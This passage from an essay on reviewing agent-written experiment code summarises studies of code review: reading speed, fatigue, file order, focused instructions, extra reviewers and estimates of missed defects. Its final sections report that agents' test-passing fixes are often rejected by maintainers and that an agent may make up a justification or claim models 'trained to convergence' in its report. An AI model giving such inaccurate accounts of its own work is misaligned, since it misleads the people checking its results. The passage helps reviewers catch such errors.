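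The evidence that slower readers find more defects is mixed. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, total reviewing time predicted the number of defects found better than any other factor measured, including experience. Every extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect found out of 22. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code that contained two security flaws. Each extra minute was associated with about 4% higher odds of noticing that the program wrote users' passwords to a log file, but had no reliable relation to noticing an outdated method of scrambling passwords. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) found no relation between reviewing time and finding either of the two defects in their experiment, and Basili and Selby found no relation either.

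One explanation is that extra time helps reviewers find defects they have to work out, but does little for defects they either recognise or don't. Someone reading patiently can follow a password through the program to the log file, but reading for longer won't help them recognise that a method is outdated. The studies can't confirm this, because participants chose how long to spend, and conscientious people may both take longer and read better.

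The detection rates of 50% to 60% in Basili and Selby's experiment come from much slower work than SmartBear recommends. Their professionals covered roughly 80 lines an hour, averaged over reading and testing. Reading alone was probably faster, but likely still well below 300 lines an hour.

At 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading the invented 1,200-line experiment would take 3 to 6 hours, in one-hour sittings. At 80 lines an hour, it would take 15 hours, compared with the 20 hours a person would have needed to do the work. Reviewers who read change B at 520 lines an hour found 35% of its defects. With a 35% chance of finding each defect, the chance of missing at least one of the two result-changing defects is 88%. A reader who takes 3 to 6 hours will probably do better than that, but none of these experiments shows how much better.

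### Fatigue and rare defects

Baum and colleagues also found that reviewers spent 30 minutes on whichever large change came first and 21 minutes on the other, and that the number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. The second large review began after about 40 minutes of reading on average, so people sped up well before SmartBear's one-hour limit.

The reviewers may have sped up because they were tired, bored or eager to finish, but some details count against plain exhaustion. They found as many defects per minute in the second large review as in the first, and spotted the swapped arguments about equally often (18 of 50 chances, against 17 of 50). The hours they had already worked that day, and how fresh they felt beforehand, barely correlated with how many defects they found. Those who took part in a quiet room at their own company cut their time less than volunteers who joined online.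 The main change towards the end was that reviewers spent less time on the code, which a reviewer can measure with a clock.

Interruptions may matter too. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers interrupted for longer were less likely to notice the logged password, but the length of interruptions had no reliable relation to whether they noticed the other flaw. Fregnan and colleagues found that interruptions had no effect on detection of either of the flaws they tested. This is thin evidence for taking breaks between parts of the code rather than in the middle of one.

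None of these experiments tested whether reviewers should stop after 60 or 90 minutes. That advice relies on a general belief about concentration, and the closest support for it is research on sustained attention. In a typical laboratory task, people watch a display for an occasional signal, and they tend to miss more signals as the session goes on. They can't pause the display or look back at it, whereas a code reviewer can reread a line, follow a variable or get up for a while. The laboratory result is therefore a reason to take breaks, but it doesn't show how long to review before taking one.

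People also apply findings from visual-search experiments to code review. Participants in these experiments look for a particular object in a series of images, and they miss it more often when few of the images contain it. If the same is true of code, reviewers who seldom see serious defects will miss a larger share of them, and experiments that use code with many defects will overestimate how well reviewers do in practice.

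The experiments described here can't show whether the rare-target effect occurs in code review. Change B had 43 defects per thousand lines, while the invented experiment has 8, of which fewer than 2 change the result. One participant remarked that they were "rarely exposed to code that bad". Baum and colleagues acknowledged that industrial code has fewer defects than theirs, and listed the effect of this difference as a question for future research. Fregnan and colleagues used a more realistic density, two defects in about 250 lines, but all their reviewers received a faulty change, as did all the participants in the study by Braz and colleagues. A test of the effect would give two groups the same defect after one had reviewed a run of clean changes and the other a run of faulty ones. Without such a comparison, the effect is a plausible but unmeasured reason to distrust a reviewer who has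 approved twenty clean experiments in a row.

### Which file comes first

GitHub and similar tools list the files of a change in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a defect's place in that list affects the chance that someone finds it. They wrote a change of five short Java files and put one defect in the first file and another in the last. For half of the participants, they renamed the files so that the two defective ones traded places. The 106 people who completed the review did not know that the code contained planted defects.

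One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, although the comment above the code included them. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program add a second shipping charge to the first.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule leaves out level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
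| Missing `break` statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the missing `break` is small enough to be chance. For the discount rule, the share of people who found the defect fell from 61% to 36% when it was in the last file, a drop of about two fifths. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds of detection, where odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it.

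Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters said afterwards that the defects' position had not affected whether they found them. Many were probably wrong, at least about the discount rule. Reviewers express more concern about file order when asked about it in general. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best way to go through a change, and 63.9% were concerned or unsure whether it made them miss bugs.

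In the experiment, about half of the reviewers found each of the two defects, and finding one had no detectable relation to finding the other. If the two are independent, about a quarter of reviewers should find both, and 26 of the 106 did. The other 75% missed at least one, even though the change was about 250 lines, well within SmartBear's limit.

Evidence from everyday reviews is weaker. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and for test files, which tend to come late in the alphabet. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds of a file receiving a comment are about half as high in a ten-file change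 as in a two-file change.

Rahman and colleagues then looked for missed bugs, counting a file as having one if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error". By this rule, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those at position 30. The difference is small, and it may come from the size of the change instead of the file's position, since only very large changes have a thirtieth file. The rule also marks 57% of all the files as faulty, which suggests that it catches a lot of ordinary maintenance. By the same measure, changes of ten files had the lowest rate of missed bugs, 35.1%, while those of two or three files had rates above 60%. If the measure were more reliable, this would be a serious objection to the advice to keep changes small.

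If alphabetical order is a poor choice, grouping related code should be better. Baum and colleagues tested this by showing reviewers two large changes, one with related parts next to each other and the other in a deliberately poor order. When both orders kept each file intact, the typical reviewer found 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one, but only 18 people made that comparison and the difference could be due to chance. Two further comparisons showed no clear benefit. Twenty-six reviewers rated the badly ordered change as more complicated, while 13 rated the well-ordered one as more complicated, so a good order at least seems to make the reading feel easier.

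The stronger argument for keeping related code together is the same experiment's result on working memory. Baum and colleagues looked separately at delocalized defects, which a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The swapped arguments are an example, because the call looks fine until the reader compares it with the definition. People with more working memory tended to find more of these defects (a correlation of 0.24), but the correlation was practically zero for defects visible in one place.

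Several silent errors in experiment code are delocalized, meaning that they involve code in more than one place. For example, a program may read the learning rate in one file and build the optimizer in another, and neither file looks wrong by itself. The same applies when one script scales the data and another splits it. Reviewing code in short sittings makes it more likely that a reader will see the two halves on different days and have to remember the first while reading the second. Short sittings therefore help only if the code is divided where little information passes from one part to the next.

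### Looking for one kind of defect

Braz and colleagues found that a single instruction had a bigger effect than size, speed or order had in any of these studies. Their participants reviewed 160 lines of code that handled user registration for a website. The experimenters told everyone to take the review seriously and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group got no other instruction. The experimenters told a second group that they were interested in security problems and gave it a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups got the same security instruction and a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with 7 items that fitted this code.

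| Instructions | People | Noticed the logged password | Noticed the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Only 1 of the 33 people without the instruction noticed that the program logged passwords. They most often explained that they had concentrated on something other than security, such as the code's structure or readability. This fits what ordinary reviewers write about. A reviewer who is simply asked to "have a look" at an agent's experiment will therefore probably give much of their attention to matters that can't change the result.

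The checklists made no reliable difference once people knew what to look for, even though both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. Braz and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on formal inspections, in which checklists only sometimes helped. A checklist may still be useful as a reminder of which kinds of defect to think about, but the reviewer shouldn't expect to find more defects by using one.

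Telling reviewers what to look for doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize it. When people who had been told to look for security problems still missed the outdated method, the usual explanation was that they did not know enough about it. Telling a colleague to look for test-data leakage will help them catch scaling before the split only if they know that it is a form of leakage.

Braz and colleagues also did not measure what focused readers overlook, because they had removed other problems from the code. Another result suggests that focused readers may overlook little. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and others in which some reviewers saw a comment about one kind of bug before they began. These reviewers did not overlook bugs of other kinds, and the comment reminded them of a kind they didn't usually look for.

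Notes from the author can direct a reader's attention too. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change before review, and reviewers found almost no defects in those. SmartBear considered that authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes might have lulled reviewers into checking only that the code did what the author claimed. After examining 300 of these reviews, the company settled on the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and raised questions about other parts of the code. That shows the reviewers were paying attention, but without a known number of defects it can't show that they caught what was there. The same uncertainty arises when a reviewer finds few defects after reading an agent's fluent summary of its own experiment.

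### A reading procedure

The steps below apply these results to the invented experiment. Of its 1,200 lines, 250 measure and report accuracy, 300 prepare and split the data, 400 train the two models, and 250 handle settings, plots and files.

1. Skim all 1,200 lines before judging any of them. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking studies, by Uwano and colleagues and by Sharif and colleagues, in which people who spent longer on a first pass through the whole program found the defect sooner.

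2. Choose the order by what the result depends on and ignore the alphabet. Here that means the code that computes accuracy, then the data, then the training, with plots last. Reviewers in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gave the last file less time, and were less likely to find one of the two defects when it was there.

3. Read one part per sitting, and finish it before taking a break. At 300 lines an hour the four parts take 50, 60, 80 and 50 minutes, or 4 hours altogether. Baum and colleagues found that people catch a larger share of defects in small changes. The exact speed and the limit of about an hour come from the weaker Cisco study, so a dense 100-line function deserves more time than its length suggests, and code that has only moved deserves less.

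4. Before each sitting, write down the silent error that would do most damage in that part, and look for it deliberately. For the accuracy code, it is a metric that leaves out some of the questions. For the data, it is leakage from the test set, and for the training, a baseline that gets fewer passes than the new model. Naming the kind of problem raised detection from 3% to 46% for one flaw in the study by Braz and colleagues, and from 21% to 61% for the other.

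5. Whenever one part sets a value that another part uses, open both places side by side. In this experiment, that means following each setting, such as the learning rate, to the line where it takes effect. Baum and colleagues found that defects spread over several places are the ones that depend on the reader's memory, and having both places on screen leaves less to remember.

6. Note the start and end time of each sitting. If the training code took 80 minutes and the settings, plots and files took 15, either the last part was simple or the reader was hurrying. Baum and colleagues' reviewers cut their time by almost a third between two large changes, and the remedy is to read the hurried part again on another day, starting with the file that came last.

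## Adding a second reader and estimating what was missed

A reader who follows this procedure will still miss some defects, so the usual remedy is to have a second person read the same code. The second reader can catch more of them, and comparing the two readers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed.

### One, two or four reviewers

The best evidence on team size comes from *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), which studied developers at Lucent Technologies as they wrote a compiler for the company's telephone switches. Over 18 months the developers inspected 88 pieces of new C++ code, averaging about 300 lines each. For each piece, the researchers chose at random whether a team would have one, two or four reviewers besides the author, and whether one team or two separate teams would inspect it. If there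 were two teams, they also chose whether the author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started. They drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Reviewers read the code alone, then met with the author to agree on a list of defects.

| Comparison | Which found more defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| One reviewer or a team of two | The team of two |
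| One reviewer or two reviewers working separately | The two reviewers |
| A team of two or two reviewers working separately | No difference |
| A team of two or a team of four | No difference |
| A team of two or two teams of two | No difference |
| A team of four or two teams of two | No difference |

Repairing defects between two inspections made no reliable difference to the number found, but it could cause long delays. Most arrangements took a median of about 10 working days from the request for an inspection to the meeting. When two teams of two inspected in turn, with repairs in between, the median was 20 days. The researchers dropped that arrangement after four inspections. They also stopped using single reviewers after seven, because those reviewers found so few defects.

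Porter and colleagues report in their abstract that these arrangements had no significant effect on defect detection. That is a fair summary of the results beyond two reviewers, but the first two rows of the table show that the lone reviewer did worse, which matters to a researcher deciding whether to ask a second person.

Results varied widely within each arrangement. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) modelled the number of defects found in each of the 88 inspections. They attributed about 46% of the variation to the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers, and about 2% to team size, number of teams and repairs. The rest is unexplained.

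Longer code unsurprisingly yielded more defects, because it has more to find. The effect of the part of the compiler is hard to interpret, because particular people wrote particular parts at different stages of the project. The effect of individual reviewers is more useful, and it fits the wide differences between people that Basili and Selby measured. The follow-up also weakens the case against lone reviewers. One of the two influential reviewers never happened to inspect code alone, and team size had no detectable effect once the model accounted for the code and these two reviewers.

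### Why a second reader can still help

The Lucent results don't show that a second independent reader is useless. When two teams of two inspected the same code without repairs in between, they usually found about the same number of defects each, and almost no defect was on both lists, so the second team roughly doubled the number of defects reported to the author. Yet the combined totals were no higher than those of single teams of two inspecting other code, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of overlap. Reviewers may have tried less hard when they knew that another team would read the same code, as Basili's readers did when they expected testing to follow. Variation between pieces of code may also have hidden the benefit.

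The experiment was probably less sensitive than its designers thought. Their simulation suggested that five inspections per arrangement would be enough to reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. But the simulated code had 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines, while the real inspections found a median of 12. The simulation therefore fits the project only if the inspections missed more than three quarters of the defects. If the real code had fewer defects than the simulated code, chance played a bigger part in the results.

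If two people each had an independent 50% chance of finding any given defect, a third of the defects they found would be on both lists. In the Lucent teams, the median overlap between members was zero. Each person probably found well under half of the defects, or they were looking for different things, and either way many defects were left for someone else to find.

People who meet as a team are not independent readers. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) lists known problems of group meetings, including leaving the work to others, going along with the majority and keeping quiet for fear of raising something stupid. At Lucent, teams of four rejected a larger share of possible defects at the meeting than teams of two did, and the researchers suspected that some of the rejected defects were real. Two people who check an agent's experiment should therefore finish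 their own lists before they talk to each other.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Two readers' separate lists can also help estimate how many defects both missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a new sample. If many animals in the new sample have marks, the population is small. The same reasoning applies to defects when two people read the same code separately.

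Suppose that reader A finds 5 defects in the invented experiment, reader B finds 4, and 2 of these are the same. B found 2 of A's 5 defects, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the defects, then B's 4 defects are 40% of the total, and the total is 10. In general,

estimated total = A's count × B's count ÷ number on both lists

which here is 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10. Together the readers found 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 different defects, so an estimated 3 are still in the code.

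The formula assumes that both people read the same version, that neither influences the other, and that every defect is equally easy to find. The readers can differ in skill, because the calculation never uses A's detection rate. With counts this small, though, a single shared defect more or less changes the answer completely:

| Defects on both lists | Different defects found | Estimated total | Estimated still unfound |
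|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| 0 | 9 | No answer | Unknown |

One variant avoids dividing by zero by adding 1 to each of the three counts and subtracting 1 from the result. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) credit it to Chapman in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. It gives 6 × 5 ÷ 3 − 1 = 9 for the example, and would give 29 if the two lists had nothing in common. The estimate is still very uncertain, and Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer to report a range of plausible totals.

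### When both readers find the same easy defects

Some defects are easier to find than others. Suppose that 5 of the 10 defects in the invented experiment are easy and 5 are hard, and that each reader has a 90% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reader still finds 5 on average, but about 4.1 defects, almost all of them easy, are now on both lists. The estimated total is therefore 5 × 5 ÷ 4.1, or about 6.1. The two readers have found 5.9 different defects between them, so the estimate implies that only 0.2 remain. In fact about 4 remain, nearly all of them hard.

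The size of the error depends on how much the chance of detection varies from defect to defect. If that chance has mean m and standard deviation s, then for reasonably large counts

estimated total ≈ true total ÷ (1 + (s ÷ m)²)

In the example, m is 0.5 and s is 0.4, which gives 10 ÷ 1.64, or 6.1 again. The estimate is right only if s is zero.

El Emam and Laitenberger simulated this problem with 30 defects and two readers of equal, average ability, and estimated the totals with Chapman's variant. They ran 1,000 inspections for each mixture of easy and hard defects. The typical estimate was 3% too low when every defect was easy, 33% too low when a third were hard, and 57% too low when two thirds were hard. In the last case, the readers found about 9 defects and the estimated total was about 13, which implied that about 4 were left when the true number was 21.

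Experiment code probably resembles the mixtures with many hard defects. Two competent readers will both notice an option that no later line uses, and both may miss a baseline trained with an unsuitable learning rate. Their lists will then be nearly the same, so they will estimate that few defects remain.

The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on how the code prepares the data and B on how it measures accuracy, they will find few of the same defects even if together they find most of them. El Emam and Laitenberger therefore advise against giving readers different kinds of defect to look for when the estimate will be used. But dividing the work this way may well catch more defects, so a researcher with only two readers has to choose. For a single experiment, catching more defects usually matters more than estimating how many there are.

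### Planting defects

The other method needs only one reader and some seeded defects. The share of the planted defects that the reader finds serves as the detection rate for the natural ones too:

estimated total of natural defects = natural defects found × defects planted ÷ planted defects found

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace the idea of planting defects to a 1972 IBM report by Harlan Mills, who proposed it for testing. They also report an objection by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

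Suppose a colleague plants 5 defects in the agent's experiment, and the reader finds 4 of those and 4 of the 10 natural ones. The formula gives 4 × 5 ÷ 4 = 5 natural defects in total, so only 1 seems to be left, while 6 really are. The estimate is too low because the reader caught 80% of the planted defects but only 40% of the natural ones. Luck adds to the uncertainty, since a reader with a true detection rate of 50% will find at least 4 of 5 planted defects about 19% of the time. Experiments that use seeded defects, such as those by Baum and Fregnan and their colleagues, may also overstate everyday detection rates because seeded defects can be easier to find than natural ones.

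The remedy is to plant defects that resemble the ones that matter. In a study at Bosch Telecom, either the code's author or a very experienced developer planted the defects (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999, *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*). The defects had to be typical of those that testing usually uncovers, and compilers and similar tools could not be able to detect them. For experiment code, a colleague could make the program compute the scaling statistics from all rows, or leave unanswered questions out of the accuracy calculation. The colleague should run the code to confirm that the reported number changes, and keep a list of the planted defects so that all of them can be removed afterwards.

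The Bosch study also tested a method that takes much less work, asking readers what share of the defects they think they found. Thirty professional developers each read one of three C modules, of 375 to 666 lines, with 8 to 11 known defects. The totals implied by their answers had a median error of zero, and the middle half ranged from 25% too low to 21% too high. For code with 10 defects, that means estimates of about 7.5 to 12. Basili and Selby's code readers also estimated their own results well. But the Bosch developers had a checklist and read code typical of their company. A researcher who doesn't know how much training a baseline normally gets has no reason to allow for a defect in that training when estimating what they missed.

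### Tests on real inspections

Porter and colleagues tried to estimate the total number of defects at Lucent from the reviewers' lists, but gave up because reviewers often had no defects in common. Researchers at Bell Labs had earlier made such estimates for design inspections. They didn't know the true totals, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said they did, but this is weak support, because inspectors who miss the same defects will find a low estimate plausible too.

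Briand and colleagues tested six formulas for estimating the total number of defects, using requirements documents whose true totals were known and in some cases close to 30. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read the documents separately, and the researchers applied each formula to every possible team of two or more of these readers. The formulas usually gave totals that were too low, and with fewer than four readers none was accurate enough to use. For three readers, the formula the researchers judged best still had a typical error of more than 27%. For four or five readers, formulas that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had typical errors of 5% to 16%. The documents were in ordinary English, and the results may differ for code.

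El Emam and Laitenberger reached a more favourable conclusion about two readers because they asked whether the estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting the code again, which doesn't always require an accurate total. By that standard, Chapman's variant usually did better than the common practice of never inspecting anything twice. But it was often right less than 70% of the time, and it did badly when many defects were hard to find. In the simulation where two thirds were hard to find, the readers caught only about 30% of the defects. An organisation that wanted to catch at least 57% should have ordered another inspection every time, but the estimate led to that decision in only 20% of cases.

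It is therefore worth reading the code again when the estimate of missed defects is high, but a low estimate from two readers is not a good reason to stop.

### The chance that a result-changing defect survives

One reader with a 50% detection rate leaves a 75% chance that at least one of the two result-changing defects survives. With two independent readers at 50%, each defect escapes both of them with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so they catch it with probability 75%. They catch both defects with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, which leaves a 44% chance that at least one survives. For n independent readers with detection rate p,

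chance that at least one of the 2 survives = 1 − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)²

| Detection rate of each reader | One reader | Two readers | Three readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 88% | 67% | 47% |
| 50% | 75% | 44% | 23% |
| 60% | 64% | 29% | 12% |
| 80% | 36% | 8% | 2% |

A second reader helps a great deal, but the chance is still 44%. At a detection rate of 50%, it takes five independent readers to bring it below one in ten.

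These figures assume that A and B miss defects independently. If both have the same training, or both know equally little about the data, B will tend to miss what A missed. Let c be the chance that B misses a defect that A has missed. If each reader detects 50% of defects, both miss a given defect with probability 0.5 × c, and the chance that at least one of the two result-changing defects survives is 1 − (1 − 0.5c)².

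| Chance that B misses what A missed (c) | Chance that at least one of the 2 survives |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 44% |
| 60% | 51% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 75% |

Shared blind spots also make the two-reader estimate too low. At c = 80%, A and B each find 5 of the 10 defects and have 4 in common. The formula estimates 6.25 defects in total, and A and B have already found 6, which implies that almost none are left when 4 are. There is a 64% chance that at least one of those 4 changes the result.

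None of these studies measured c for silent errors in experiment code. The separate lists at Lucent suggest that professional reviewers often notice different things, but the lists don't include defects that everyone missed. The safest second reader is one who knows something the first doesn't, such as how the baseline is normally trained or how the data was collected. An AI reviewer can also be the second reader if it doesn't miss the same things as the person.

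Telling a reader what to look for can help more than adding a second reader. At the rates Braz and colleagues measured for the logged password, there would have been about a 6% chance that at least one of two independent readers caught it without the security instruction, compared with 46% for a single reader who had the instruction.

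## What changes when an agent wrote the code

The detection rates in the previous sections come from people reading code that other people wrote. An agent may make different kinds of mistakes, write code faster than a person can, and be less able to explain why a line is there. Since 2025, researchers have published many studies of what agents' code looks like, but very few of how well people review it.

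### Defects that scanners can count

The largest comparisons of human and AI code use static analysers, programs that check code against a list of rules without running it. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) collected Python and Java functions from more than 17,000 GitHub projects. They used each function's docstring, the short description at its top, as the prompt for ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder, which gave them over 500,000 samples. In Python, the models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the human developers, and in Java about 22,000 more. The models produced more samples with security flaws in both languages.

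In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, the same team (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) later added the language C and enlarged the collection to 787,562 pairs of functions. The AI-written functions were about half as long as the human ones and had about half as many branches. Human code had the problems typical of old, much-edited projects, while AI code repeated simple defects, such as parameters that a function accepts and never uses. The AI code again did worse on security in Python and Java, but in C the human code had more of the severe memory errors.

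These totals depend on how the rules define a defect. Cotroneo and colleagues left out rules about style, but one of the remaining Python rules flags code with too many nested blocks, and deeply nested code can still compute the right accuracy. None of the example rules they list would flag any of the five invented Python fragments from the first section, which are all valid code. A scanner without information about which questions an accuracy figure should cover can't detect that a filter has removed the wrong ones. The comparisons are therefore almost no evidence of how many silent errors of that sort people and models make.

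The unused parameters are an exception worth following up. Some are harmless leftovers, but others are settings that never take effect, like the learning rate in the invented fragment. The scanner reports both the same way, so a person has to look at each one, which takes little time because the scanner gives the line number.

Other comparisons favour AI-written code. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in models' answers to programming questions than in human answers from the same dataset. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests that five commercial agents and a matched group of people made between December 2024 and July 2025. Projects reverted 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. Agents' code was also less likely to contain signs of a security weakness, the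 opposite of what Cotroneo and colleagues found for isolated functions. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models and some from the setting, since changes in a live project have to fit the code around them.

A low revert rate is good evidence that code has few failures of the kind people notice, but much weaker evidence that experiment code is correct. A bug in experiment code can produce a wrong number without anyone noticing, so nobody reverts the change.

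An agent that runs its own code also removes some defects before the reviewer sees it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that a substantial proportion of the most common bugs came from hallucination, in which a model invents something such as a nonexistent library function. Calling a missing function stops the program, so the agent sees the error message and repairs the call before review. Suppose the first draft of the invented experiment had 25 defects, 15 of which crashed the program. The agent fixes those 15 and delivers the other 10, including the 2 that change the result. The share of defects that change the result therefore rises from 8% in the draft to 20% in the delivered code. Human authors who test their code before review also remove defects this way, but an agent can run and repair its code dozens of times, until it produces no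 error messages.

### Patches that pass their tests

People can judge intent, which scanners can't. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an agent a reported problem from a real open-source project and then runs tests on the agent's fix. METR paid four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 fixes by five models, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each fix without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

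Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written fixes that passed the tests, even after METR corrected for the maintainers' own inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had once accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. When both scores are expressed as a percentage of what the human fixes achieved, the agents' acceptance rate was about 24 points below their test pass rate.

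Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke something else. Others were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which would do no harm in a script that produces one table. Therefore, less than half of the test-passing code has a fault that changes its behaviour.

The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and METR says its result doesn't show a limit on what agents can do. The result does show that passing the available tests is weaker evidence than it looks, even in mature projects with tests written for the exact problem. Research code usually has far fewer tests, and few of the scientists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed mentioned using any.

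METR's data also contain the closest thing to a test of how well people catch known defects in agents' code. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 problems, and METR found a valid fix among them for only one problem. If a failed test always marks a real defect, the maintainers missed almost none. But they rejected about a third of the human fixes and a larger share of the agents' fixes that had passed, so they would have rejected many of the failing ones even without noticing the defect. The human fixes also changed only about 17 lines on average, and a high detection rate on changes of that size would be weak evidence of how well reviewers catch defects in a 1,200-line experiment.

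### How much code arrives

Agents already write a lot of public code. *VeeReview* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents made in 116,211 GitHub repositories, an average of about eight per repository.

Studies disagree on whether agents typically make larger code changes than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests made with the help of agents and 95,759 made by people alone, from 391 Java repositories. The median change was 93 lines with an agent and 52 without, although both kinds usually touched three Java files. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents made smaller and more localised changes, while people touched more files. It also found that changes by Claude Code and Codex varied more in size than those by Devin, Cursor and Copilot.

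One reason for the conflict may be that agents and people often work in different projects. *VeeReview* found no suitable human pull request to compare with in the same repository for 2,194 of its 3,760 agent pull requests. A difference in size between agent and human pull requests can therefore reflect the projects rather than who wrote the code.

The finding that AI-written functions are half as long doesn't settle the matter either, because the models in that comparison saw only a description of each function, while the human versions may have gained special cases over years of use. Improta and colleagues warn that code that doesn't handle errors and edge cases fails in ways that unit tests don't catch. In an experiment, an edge case might be a question that the model being tested left unanswered, and a program may be shorter because it doesn't handle that case.

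None of these medians describes experiment code. A developer working with an agent on a Java program usually asks for one change at a time, while a researcher may ask for a whole experiment and get it all at once. The invented experiment is about 13 times as long as Milanese and colleagues' median agent change. Baum and colleagues' reviewers were already missing almost two thirds of the defects at 233 lines.

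Software projects have some protection against oversized changes, because somebody has to accept them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies in which larger agent changes were less likely to be merged, and in one of them this was true for every agent. An experiment's code doesn't have to be merged before its result is used, so a researcher can copy the accuracy into a paper without anyone having read any of the 1,200 lines.

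### Reading without the author's reasons

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls this a control gate built into human programming. The gate disappears when an agent writes the change and the automated checks pass, because nothing then shows whether the reviewer understood the change. Spinellis adds that people judge their own understanding poorly, citing research in which students believed they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers in much more detail than they could.

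An experiment by Basili and Selby suggests a way for reviewers to check whether they understand an agent's code. The code readers in that experiment had to describe what each piece of code did, and they judged their own results well. A reviewer who writes one sentence on what each function in the agent's experiment does will soon find a function they can't describe.

Some of the missing knowledge isn't in the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analysed what practitioners write about reviewing AI-written code. They often complain that the code arrives without a design rationale because no person formed one, and one described the reviewer's job as "reconstructing intent". Three of the five silent errors depend on intent. If a colleague trains the old model for 2 epochs, the reviewer can ask why and may learn that it had already been trained elsewhere. An agent will also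 answer, but it may make up a justification on the spot for a choice nobody considered.

The same problem affects the documents that come with the code. Kamalı and colleagues warn that people tend to accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions without verifying them. In their example, an agent links a small change to the wrong task. If the author doesn't correct the link, later summaries are based on the wrong purpose, and the system may choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. In the invented experiment, the agent's report might state that both models "trained to convergence", and a reader who believes it has no reason to check the number of epochs.

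Spinellis also argues that AI-written faults are harder to see. A reviewer may catch a colleague's slip or misunderstanding by thinking about the problem differently, he writes, whereas a language model produces code that looks plausible even when it's wrong. Such faults may be harder to see than careless slips, but people write plausible faults too, like the one in Basili and Selby's plotting program. The argument is stronger if it rests on tidiness, because reviewers can use clumsy names and leftover fragments to find where a colleague was confused or rushed, but an agent may write its worst function as neatly as its best.

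*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Their most common concern was subtle bugs that pass review, named by 13, and 12 feared losing their own understanding of the code. These answers don't show how often either problem occurs.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Spinellis cites research from several critical fields in which people accepted wrong automated recommendations and overlooked problems that the system didn't flag. In the invented experiment, a reviewer making the first error would approve the filter that drops unanswered questions, and one making the second would miss that the learning rate never reaches the optimizer.

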